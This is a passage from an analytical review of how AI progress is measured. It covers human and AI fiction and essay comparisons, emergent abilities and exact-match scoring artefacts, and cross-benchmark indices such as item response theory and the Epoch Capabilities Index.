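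Ismayilzada and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, from 2024, in which Orwig and colleagues gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the same five-sentence task. Lay raters found no significant difference in creativity between the models' stories and those of average people. If models had already caught up with average writers by that measure, later comparisons with average writers had limited room to show progress.

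In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human evaluators who did not know where the stories came from rated human and AI stories largely alike in quality. The only significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the AI stories. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reports in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) that the psychologist Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and her colleagues tested 1,682 readers on three human stories and three AI versions of them. According to the headline, readers found the AI fiction more immersive. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) adds that people were not very good at telling the two apart.

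The large number of readers makes the Villanova result reliable for those stories, but three pairs are too few to show much about how AI fiction compares with human fiction in general. The AI versions also started from human stories, so people had already invented much of what was in them.

### Newer and older models with the same readers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to measuring a rate of improvement. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. Forty of the pairs consisted of a story by GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and one by GPT-4o (first released in 2024). Both models wrote from the same 20 premises. Most of these came from a Reddit writing forum, from posts too recent to have been in GPT-5's training data.

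Each reader chose the better story overall and on each of five qualities, and could not call a tie. GPT-5 wrote one set of stories with its default amount of reasoning and another with about 1.5 times as much. The table shows how often readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's.

| Quality | GPT-5, default reasoning | GPT-5, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking emotion | 70.7% | 62.9% |
| Empathy | 68.6% | 69.3% |
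| Engagement | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| Authenticity | 55.7% | 52.1% |
| Narrative complexity | 55.0% | 52.9% |
| Overall | 60.0% | 62.9% |

An overall preference of 60% to 63% for GPT-5 over GPT-4o corresponds to a lead of about 70 to 90 Elo points. For the default setting, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 78%, or from about 45 Elo points behind GPT-4o to 215 points ahead, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight decline to a substantial improvement.

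Much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among the readers, whose agreement score was 0.07, barely above chance. Across all 60 pairs in the study, which also included two DeepSeek models, one reader preferred the reasoning model 80% of the time and another only 37%. The researchers checked completion times and the effect of leaving out each reader, and concluded that the readers had different tastes, not that some had been careless. A panel of model judges, by contrast, preferred GPT-5 in every pair.

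Even with so wide an interval, the fiction result contrasts sharply with mathematics, where GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o on AIME problems. If its fiction had improved as obviously, seven readers would probably have agreed more often that it was better.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, looked for improvement in individual phrases. They asked 26 professional writers to read passages closely, half by people and half by models. The human passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and the models wrote theirs from summaries of those passages. A phrase counted as creative only if a writer found that it made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original. One phrase by GPT-5, about a whisper that embarrassed some chairs, was unusual but did not fit its context.

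The main experiment used two models with public training data, OLMo and its larger successor OLMo-2. The odds that a phrase was creative were 0.50 times as high for OLMo as for human writers, and 0.59 times as high for OLMo-2. If one human phrase in ten is creative, about one OLMo phrase in 19 is. The researchers then tested two of the leading models of 2025. GPT-5 had 0.51 times the human odds and Claude 4.1 had 0.52 times, about the same as the much weaker OLMo.

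Original phrasing seems not to have improved over several years in which other skills did, but the comparison is too small to settle the matter. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 each wrote only five passages, and only four of the 26 writers judged them. The interval for GPT-5 runs from 0.28 to 0.94, so its phrases could have been nearly as creative as the human ones. The comparison was well designed, since it used the same task as the main experiment and readers from the same group.

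The newest models in both experiments are from 2025, so the results don't show how readers would compare them with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which set the mathematics records of late 2026 or came out around the same time.

### Essays in examinations and coursework

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same exams. Both models scored 2 out of 5 on each of the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in English language and English literature, which American high-school students take for college credit. Both scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. But on the GRE's mathematics section, GPT-4 scored at about the 80th percentile of human candidates, up from GPT-3.5's 25th.

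The essay scales are coarse enough to hide some improvement. A score of 2 in AP English Language covered the 14th to the 44th percentile, so a model could have overtaken 30% of candidates without its score changing. The AP exams also include multiple-choice questions, so their totals reflect reading as well as writing. Still, the unchanged scores are evidence against a jump in essay writing as large as the one in mathematics.

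In *Evaluating the Performance of 3 Large Language Models in Higher Education*, Hunt and Di Miceli (2026) gave university coursework questions in computer science education and biomedical science to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. They did this in April 2024 and again in February 2026. Each product wrote six essays per round, and two people marked every essay out of 100 without seeing earlier marks. A mark of 40 was a pass and 70 was a first, the top class of a British degree.

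The average marks did not differ significantly between the two years. The markers agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.76 in both rounds, so disagreement between them does not fully explain the lack of change. Marks rose significantly in computer science education but hardly changed in biomedical science.

These results come from few essays. The published statistics imply 72 marks in total, two for each of 36 essays, with only 24 marks in computer science education. The rise in that subject would therefore rest on two essays per product in each year. Treating the two marks for an essay as separate observations also makes the sample look larger than it is, because a weak essay is likely to get a low mark from both markers.

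The study kept the questions and marking scale the same, but the researchers could not control how the products changed. A free product may run a smaller model than a paid one, and its provider may limit how long the model reasons. The study therefore measures what a student could get for free, and cannot show that the best available models wrote no better essays in 2026 than in 2024. If the markers scored each batch in its own year, their standards could also have risen after two years of reading AI essays, which would hide an improvement. Mixing the old and new essays before marking them would remove that problem.

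The average mark did not change, but essay length and the share of invented references did. In a separate test of following a word limit, ChatGPT's essays fell from 97% of the requested length to 75%, and Copilot's fell from 101% to 77%, while Gemini's rose from 75% to 93%. Across all the products and both subjects, the researchers classed 35 of 80 references (44%) in 2024 as probably invented, compared with 30 of 103 (29%) in 2026. Most of that improvement came from Gemini's biomedical essays. Without them, the share fell only from 24% to 20%.

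*EssayBench* (2025) compares 15 models on 728 Chinese prompts for argumentative, narrative, descriptive and expository essays, with separate scoring criteria for each type. It reports one round of testing, so its results rank the models but do not give a rate of improvement. If the test were repeated, the separate criteria could show whether a model had improved at one type of essay, such as description, but not at another, such as argument.

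### What an average score can hide

Suppose markers give an essay up to 10 points each for fluency, structure, originality and critical argument. An older model gets 5, 5, 3 and 3, for a total of 16 out of 40. A newer one gets 9, 8, 3 and 3, for a total of 23. The score rises from 40% to 58%, but the newer model's ideas are no more original and its arguments are no better. The next model can gain only three more points from fluency and structure, so if originality and argument stay at 3, progress will seem to stop abruptly.

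Pairwise comparison can exaggerate the same change. Suppose 70% of readers judge mainly by fluency and always choose the newer model, while the other 30% judge by originality, see no difference and choose at random. The newer model wins 85% of comparisons, which puts it about 300 Elo points ahead. The rating accurately summarizes these readers' choices, but it doesn't show a large gain in writing ability generally.

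The results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o may show a mild version of this. Readers favoured GPT-5 most clearly on empathy, where the intervals for both settings exclude 50%, and were almost evenly divided on narrative complexity. Since the researchers calculated many intervals without adjusting for their number, one or two could exclude 50% by chance. The difference between qualities is a reason to test them separately in a larger study, but it is not yet evidence that GPT-5's plots had failed to improve on GPT-4o's.

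In Hunt and Di Miceli's study, the average mark may have hidden progress in critical argument. Markers often complained in 2024 that the essays were superficial or lacked critical analysis. This problem seemed to have eased by 2026, although many essays still had weak analysis. The size of the change is unknown because the researchers relied on the markers' comments and did not mark critical analysis separately.

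Some weaknesses, such as repetition, show up only when researchers compare a model's stories with each other. If a model gives a hundred users much the same story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter, each of them might enjoy it and give it a high mark. The average mark would then be high, and nobody would have noticed the repetition.

Ismayilzada and colleagues measured the variety of stories by calculating how far each one was in meaning from all the others written with the same three words. Human stories were more varied than the models' for every set of words. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in at most 240 model stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared only twice. The comparison pooled 60 models, so one model's habits cannot explain the repetition.

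*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models produced significantly less varied writing than people did, and larger models' writing was sometimes less varied than that of smaller ones. It also cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which a model repeated plot elements across several stories, whereas human writers rarely repeated one another's plots.

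AI stories resemble one another in their narrative choices as well as their favourite words. *StoryScope* compared stories by these choices and found that those of five AI models formed a tight cluster, well apart from human stories. After the researchers had edited the texts for style, a classifier could still tell AI stories from human ones, scoring 93.9% on F1, a measure of accuracy. A newer model that drops an overused word or punctuation mark may therefore produce stories that read better but are still much the same kind of story.

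In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) measured how predictable the next sentence of a story is. Sui gave 28 models the beginning of a professional writer's story and had each write the next sentence. To compare that sentence with the original, the same model calculated how surprising each was. The surprise of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of 1 in 4 has a surprise of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 64 has 6 bits.

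By this measure, the human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models' own. Part of that is inevitable, because a model tends to write what it considers probable. Sui therefore relied mainly on a second measure, which subtracts how probable the sentence would be without the story before it:

log P(sentence | story so far) − log P(sentence alone)

A high value means the earlier text makes the sentence much easier to predict. Human sentences had lower values than the models' sentences for all the models tested. The gap was wider for models trained to follow instructions or to reason than for versions that had only been pretrained. The training that makes a model more useful for other tasks may therefore make its fiction more predictable.

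More surprising writing is not always better, since a string of random words would be very surprising. Sui found that less predictable writing tended to have higher quality scores, but that the benefit shrank at the extremes. Saakyan and colleagues found that about 91% of the phrases with the rarest word combinations did not meet the study's definition of creative. In text written by the OLMo models, rarer phrases were also less likely to fit the context, which was not true of human writing. A model could therefore score higher on a simple novelty measure by using rare phrases that make its writing worse.

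The models of late 2026 have moved away from some of their predecessors' habits. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector that checks a story's outline for AI-generated ideas. It caught 97% of stories by five older models, but only 79% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, 63% by GPT-6 Astra and 51% by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. A related detector that checks prose caught only 17% of Fable 5.1's stories. Newer models may be producing more original ideas, or they may have replaced their old habits with new ones that the detectors had not been trained to recognise.

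There is some evidence that the newer models have new habits. Pangram 4, a commercial detector, still identified at least 99% of the stories by each of the four newer models as AI-written. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the company behind 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A recognisable style is not necessarily bad, since many human authors have one too. Detectors cannot measure whether readers find the new stories more original.

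## How the choice of metric can turn steady improvement into a jump

Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so a model's score may barely move for a long time while the model improves, then climb steeply. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many sudden gains this explains. They were mostly comparing small models with large ones, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing last year's models with this year's.

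### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted test scores from five families of language models against training computation. In all eight of their main graphs, the smaller models did about as well as guessing, and scores rose well above that level past a certain size.

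On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero through several tenfold increases in training computation, then did much better at 13 billion parameters (the weights inside the model). Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

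Gains like these are hard to predict because the flat part of the curve gives no sign of the rise that follows. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without the redesign they had suggested.

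Wei and colleagues considered whether exact-match scoring was hiding gradual gains. They called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because scores also jumped on tests where a model only chooses between options.

### Fifty steps without a mistake

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the metric can produce such jumps by itself. Suppose an answer takes L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all L steps are right, so the expected score is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For a 50-step answer, this gives:

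| Success at each step | Average number of wrong steps | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |

A marker who deducted one point for each wrong step would give average marks of 45, 47.5 and 49.5 out of 50. Under exact-match scoring, the first improvement adds 7 points and the second adds 53. Raising p by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.03 points to the score when p is 90% and about 3 points when p is 99%.

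To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues treat each token as a step and use the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows. For a single token, loss is the surprise of the correct token, calculated here as −ln p. If loss falls as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, then p is exp(−(N/c)^α), and the score on an answer of L tokens is

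exp(−L(N/c)^α)

The formula also limits how sudden a jump can be. Increasing L has the same effect as increasing c, so a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without making it any steeper on the usual logarithmic scale. For example, if the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves with each new model, scores on the 50-step answer rise over four generations from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. The rise would look more abrupt if researchers tested only the first and last models, and they often have few sizes to test. PaLM came in three sizes, each roughly eight times as large as the one before.

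### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-examined GPT-3's arithmetic by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, success on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. On this metric, performance improved smoothly with model size. Exact-match scores also fell with answer length at roughly the rate that p^L predicts. However, they had only four model sizes, which is few for judging whether a curve is smooth.

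The second test used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The researchers searched for jumps by dividing the total gain in score by the typical change from one model size to the next. Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 would give a result of 4, while scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 40 would give 40. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a separate list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand.

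The 92% would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. If most results use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family (about 88,000, from their figures), some would look like jumps by chance.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in models that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. One set of models learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the models grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed limit, the score rose sharply at a certain model size. They got similar jumps by requiring other models to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row.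 These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but they don't establish that metrics caused the jumps reported in language models.

### Success rates too low to register

A small test can make a slight ability look like none. If a model solves 0.5% of problems of a certain kind, it will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

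In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let small models attempt each question up to 100,000 times. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. Models that would have scored zero on a normal test had success rates of around 0.001%, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

Hu and colleagues' results also count against part of the p^L explanation. They proved that if each step improves according to the usual scaling formula, a task with several steps should improve at a constant or slowing rate, because the hardest steps increasingly limit the score. They measured the rate by plotting log(−log score) against log N, which gives a straight line for the formula above. They then tested models on eight tasks that required following unusual patterns given in the prompt. Improvement sped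 up as models grew on five of them. The other three were too hard for the smallest models, so their curves were incomplete.

The experiment used only 20 questions per task and models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. This fits their curves, but they acknowledge that they have not looked inside the models to check.

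### Jumps on continuous metrics

All-or-nothing scoring does not cause every jump, because some remain under metrics that register small improvements. Jason Wei gives an example from BIG-Bench in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a task in which models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Scores that give partial credit still rise sharply at the same model size, and even the loss has a large kink.

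Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same text. They compared the models by pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rather than by size, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

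For the two multiple-choice exams, the researchers also measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. This probability stayed flat until about the same point, even though all-or-nothing scoring cannot affect it. The researchers did not report this check for the GSM8K word problems, so p^L could still explain the delay in mathematics. The threshold of 2.2 is not universal, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

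Du and colleagues also dispute one of Schaeffer and colleagues' results. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored its multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (lower is better). But a Brier score can improve without any better answers. On a four-option test, a model that always picks A with full confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though both are only guessing. Du and colleagues argue that only the largest LaMDA model did better than this kind of guessing on the four tasks in question.

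They make a similar objection to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), which reports smooth progress on tasks where improvement was thought to be sudden. The models assigned increasing probability to the wrong options as well as the right ones. A continuous metric is useful only if it tracks the ability being tested.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, accepted at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) attributes jumps to luck in training. The researchers trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed, the number that sets details such as the starting weights. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share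 of successful copies rose gradually with model size.

Suppose successful copies of a model score 90% and failed ones score 2%, and the chance of success rises from 30% to 45% to 60% over three sizes. The average score then rises from 28% to 42% to 55%. But if a developer trains only one model of each size, the most likely scores are 2%, 2% and 90%. The jump is real in the sense that the third model can do something the first two cannot, but the ability does not require a model of that size, since 30% of models of the smallest size also succeed.

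The two groups stayed distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also found a true minimum size, since no model with fewer than three layers learned the general method. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated the experiment by resetting parts of Qwen2.5, an existing language model, to random weights and retraining it 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, scores for the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Guessing among the four options earns 25%, so much of this difference came from learning to reply with one of them. Some of the sudden gains on MMLU may therefore reflect learning the format more than the subjects.

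Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied versions of Pythia, a family of small models, saved at many points in training. On a task that required copying a number from earlier in the text, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next. New attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, appeared at the same time. When the researchers transferred these patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability. Because the answer is a single token and the measure is its probability, p^L cannot explain the jump.

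Averaging can also hide jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden advances are common in training but disappear in the average loss because they happen at different times. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found the same pattern for individual tokens. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that the learning was smooth. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

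Most of the direct evidence for sudden learning comes from small models and simple tasks. It shows that real jumps happen, but not how much they contributed to the large gains on competition mathematics.

### How well the formula fits a contest problem

Accuracy on some multi-step problems behaves much as p^L suggests. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on problems whose intermediate steps could be scored separately. A trend fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the five best models' accuracy on every step except the last. On some problems the last step was only a simple division, so accumulated errors are a more likely explanation for the failed prediction than a sudden ability to divide.

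The steps in contest problems differ greatly in difficulty, so it is hard to infer from a score what has improved. The table gives two invented explanations that fit GPT-4o's and o1's scores on the 2024 AIME. For simplicity, both assume that all the problems are equally hard.

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 12% | 74% |
| If all 50 steps are equally hard: success at each step | 95.8% | 99.4% |
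| If 47 steps are routine (99.9% success) and 3 are hard: success at each hard step | 50% | 92% |

If all the steps are equally hard, o1 makes the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-4o but about one-seventh as often. If three steps are much harder than the rest, o1 is far better than GPT-4o at finding the key ideas, and the exact-match rule exaggerates the change much less.

Some evidence suggests that a few steps matter most. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) had models continue their own mathematical working many times from different points. In failed solutions, it identified single tokens after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a formula with one error rate for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest. The models' 2025 USAMO proofs also failed more often because of flawed logic than arithmetic errors, which would be surprising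 if small slips had accumulated evenly.

The assumption of independence often fails as well. If a misunderstanding at the start spoils every step, the steps succeed or fail together. A model with 90% success per step might then solve 90% of its 50-step problems, instead of the 0.5% expected if the steps were independent.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as they received one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake was below 50%. With a constant 99% success rate per turn, that chance would have been 86%. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, later accuracy fell further. Earlier errors did not have this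 effect on versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering.

Reasoning models can also go back and correct their own work, which the formula p^L does not account for. If a model gets 95% of steps right on its first attempt and then catches and fixes four-fifths of its errors, its final success rate per step is 99%. On a 50-step problem, this new skill of checking raises its score from 7.7% to 60.5%, even though its first attempts at each step are no better.

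*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) gives further evidence that longer reasoning does more than add chances to fail. Continuing to reason from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20 points for one with 7 billion. Among solutions still unfinished after about 2,000 tokens, accuracy seemed to fall with length because the successful ones tended to finish and leave the group.

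All-or-nothing marking explains even less of the rise in proof scores, because the USAMO gives partial credit and the best score still went from 25% to 98% in about a year. Markers may give few points for an incomplete argument, so scores can rise faster than the number of correct steps. But a model that got most of each proof right in 2025 would have scored more than 25%.

### How well it fits a story

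One wrong step can invalidate the answer to a mathematics problem, but a clumsy sentence usually makes a story only slightly worse, and readers may not notice it. If judges mark a story on several qualities and average the marks, p^L (the chance of getting all L steps right when each has an independent chance p of being right) doesn't obviously apply.

A pass mark can still turn gradual improvement into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case as P(Z > τ), the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose a magazine accepts stories that its editor rates at 7 or more out of 10, and each model's stories vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point. If successive models average 5, 6, 7 and 8, the editor accepts about 2%, 16%, 50% and 84% of their stories. The average rises by one point each time, while the acceptance rate rises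 by 14, 34 and 34 percentage points.

Disagreement between readers makes this curve less steep. If different editors judge the stories and their tastes raise the standard deviation to 2 points, acceptances rise from 16% to 31%, 50% and then 69%. Lay readers of fiction often agree with each other little more than by chance, so their votes may change gradually even when one consistent editor would see a jump. Pairwise comparisons also turn steady improvement into uneven gains, because the win rate follows an S-shaped curve as the gap in quality grows.

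### Gradual improvement can still be important

A jump in a score may mark an important change even if the underlying ability improved gradually. In the 50-step example, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% cuts the error rate tenfold. Someone who needs one fully correct solution, and can recognise it, would need about 194 attempts on average from the weaker model but fewer than two from the stronger one.

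Wei argues that for many tasks people want the exact answer. If someone asks for 15 + 23, giving 37 partial credit for being close to 38 does not help to test whether a model can add. This is a strong reply to the view that a jump is meaningless if it disappears under another metric. It does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues' narrower claim about why the jump is sharp, and they state that language models may still have emergent abilities.

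In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height approaches a metre. Barak argues that reasoning tasks are often like this because they take many correct steps, and that people may not know what those steps are until someone has solved the task. So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss may not show which new problems it will solve.

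The same mathematics can also make progress look slower than it is. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, the longest task it can finish without error at least half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from 69 steps to 693, but adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, and found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, these results would correspond to success rates per step of about 99.99% and 99.95%.

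A gradual measure is most useful if it predicts the jump. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that such measures could do this. Hu and colleagues then used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how often a model with 2.4 billion would solve a set of programming problems. Their prediction of 5.99% was almost exactly right. On a test of guessing film titles from emoji, they predicted 0.31% and the true figure was 0.26%. In both cases the larger model still failed at least 94% of the time, so the predictions did not cover the steep part of the curve.

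*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a later project that used small models to help choose between 25 collections of training text. With continuous metrics, results on five benchmarks, including MMLU, were more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the computation. This result partly answers Wei's challenge, but choosing the better training text is easier than predicting when a score near zero will start to rise.

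## Comparing progress across different tests

A single benchmark can track progress only while models score well above zero but not yet near the maximum, a period that may last a year or two. To find out whether progress has sped up over a longer period, researchers combine results from many tests of different ages and difficulty into one series.

### One scale for models and questions

The usual method is item response theory, which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In a common version, the two-parameter logistic model, the chance of a correct answer is

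σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Suppose every question on a test has a = 1 and b = 0, and the best model's ability rises by one unit a year from −3 to 3.

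| Ability θ | Expected score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |

Ability grows at a constant rate, but the yearly gain in score triples and then shrinks. About half of the total rise comes in the middle two years. This happens even if every question takes a single step, so it is separate from the effect of exact-match scoring on long answers.

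A test's discrimination, a, also affects how quickly scores rise. If a is 3, the score climbs from 5% to 95% as ability rises from −1 to 1, which takes two years instead of six.

Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test by using a third that took both. Suppose two tests both have a = 1. The old test has a difficulty of 0, and the new test's difficulty is unknown. Model A scores 27% on the old test, so its ability is −1. Model B scores 88% on the old test, so its ability is 2. It scores 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 4. Model C takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is 5, six units above A's. An error in B's scores would shift the estimate for C, so a reliable scale needs many models that have taken several tests.

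### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this approach to link 38 benchmarks through 179 models. They applied the formula to each benchmark as a whole, replacing the chance of success on one question with the model's average score. Their 1,324 scores cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes (the benchmark version of *a*) together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The formula does not include release dates or computing power, so it does not build in a trend.

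Many scales fit the scores equally well, because the predictions stay the same if 5 is added to every ability and difficulty, or if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.

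Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same method but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index's zero is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on the index. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, a gain of 15 index points would raise a score of 50% to about 65%.

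To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the models that had the highest ability when they came out. The program chose the date of the bend. They counted a change as an acceleration if the later slope was more than twice the earlier one. In simulations with moderate noise, this method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, so they recommend it only for flagging possible changes. On the real data, it found a bend in April 2024, with the pace rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold.

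Epoch AI then ran a similar search on the index itself, using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them had set a new record. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend in the trend and kept the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the researchers also used two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. These favoured the bend by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. The early data are weak because few benchmarks cover models from before 2023. The researchers did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well as a sudden bend.

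### Which curve predicts later scores

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) goes further by testing eight curves on four measures of progress. The first is the ECI. The second is the logarithm of a model's time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

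The third measure is a mathematics index that the researchers built from results on individual questions in the hardest level of MATH, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and MathArena's contests. They fitted the two-parameter model to these results and anchored the scale by setting a = 1 and b = 0 for a question of median difficulty. The fourth is an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

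In the table, y is the level of progress and t is time in years. The other letters are numbers that the researchers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = s + rt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant within each group |
| Broken line | At most one bend, if the data support it | Changes once at most |
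| Line with a logarithmic term | y = s + t(r + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = s + rt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | y = s + r(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = s + re^(ct) | Rises in proportion to itself |
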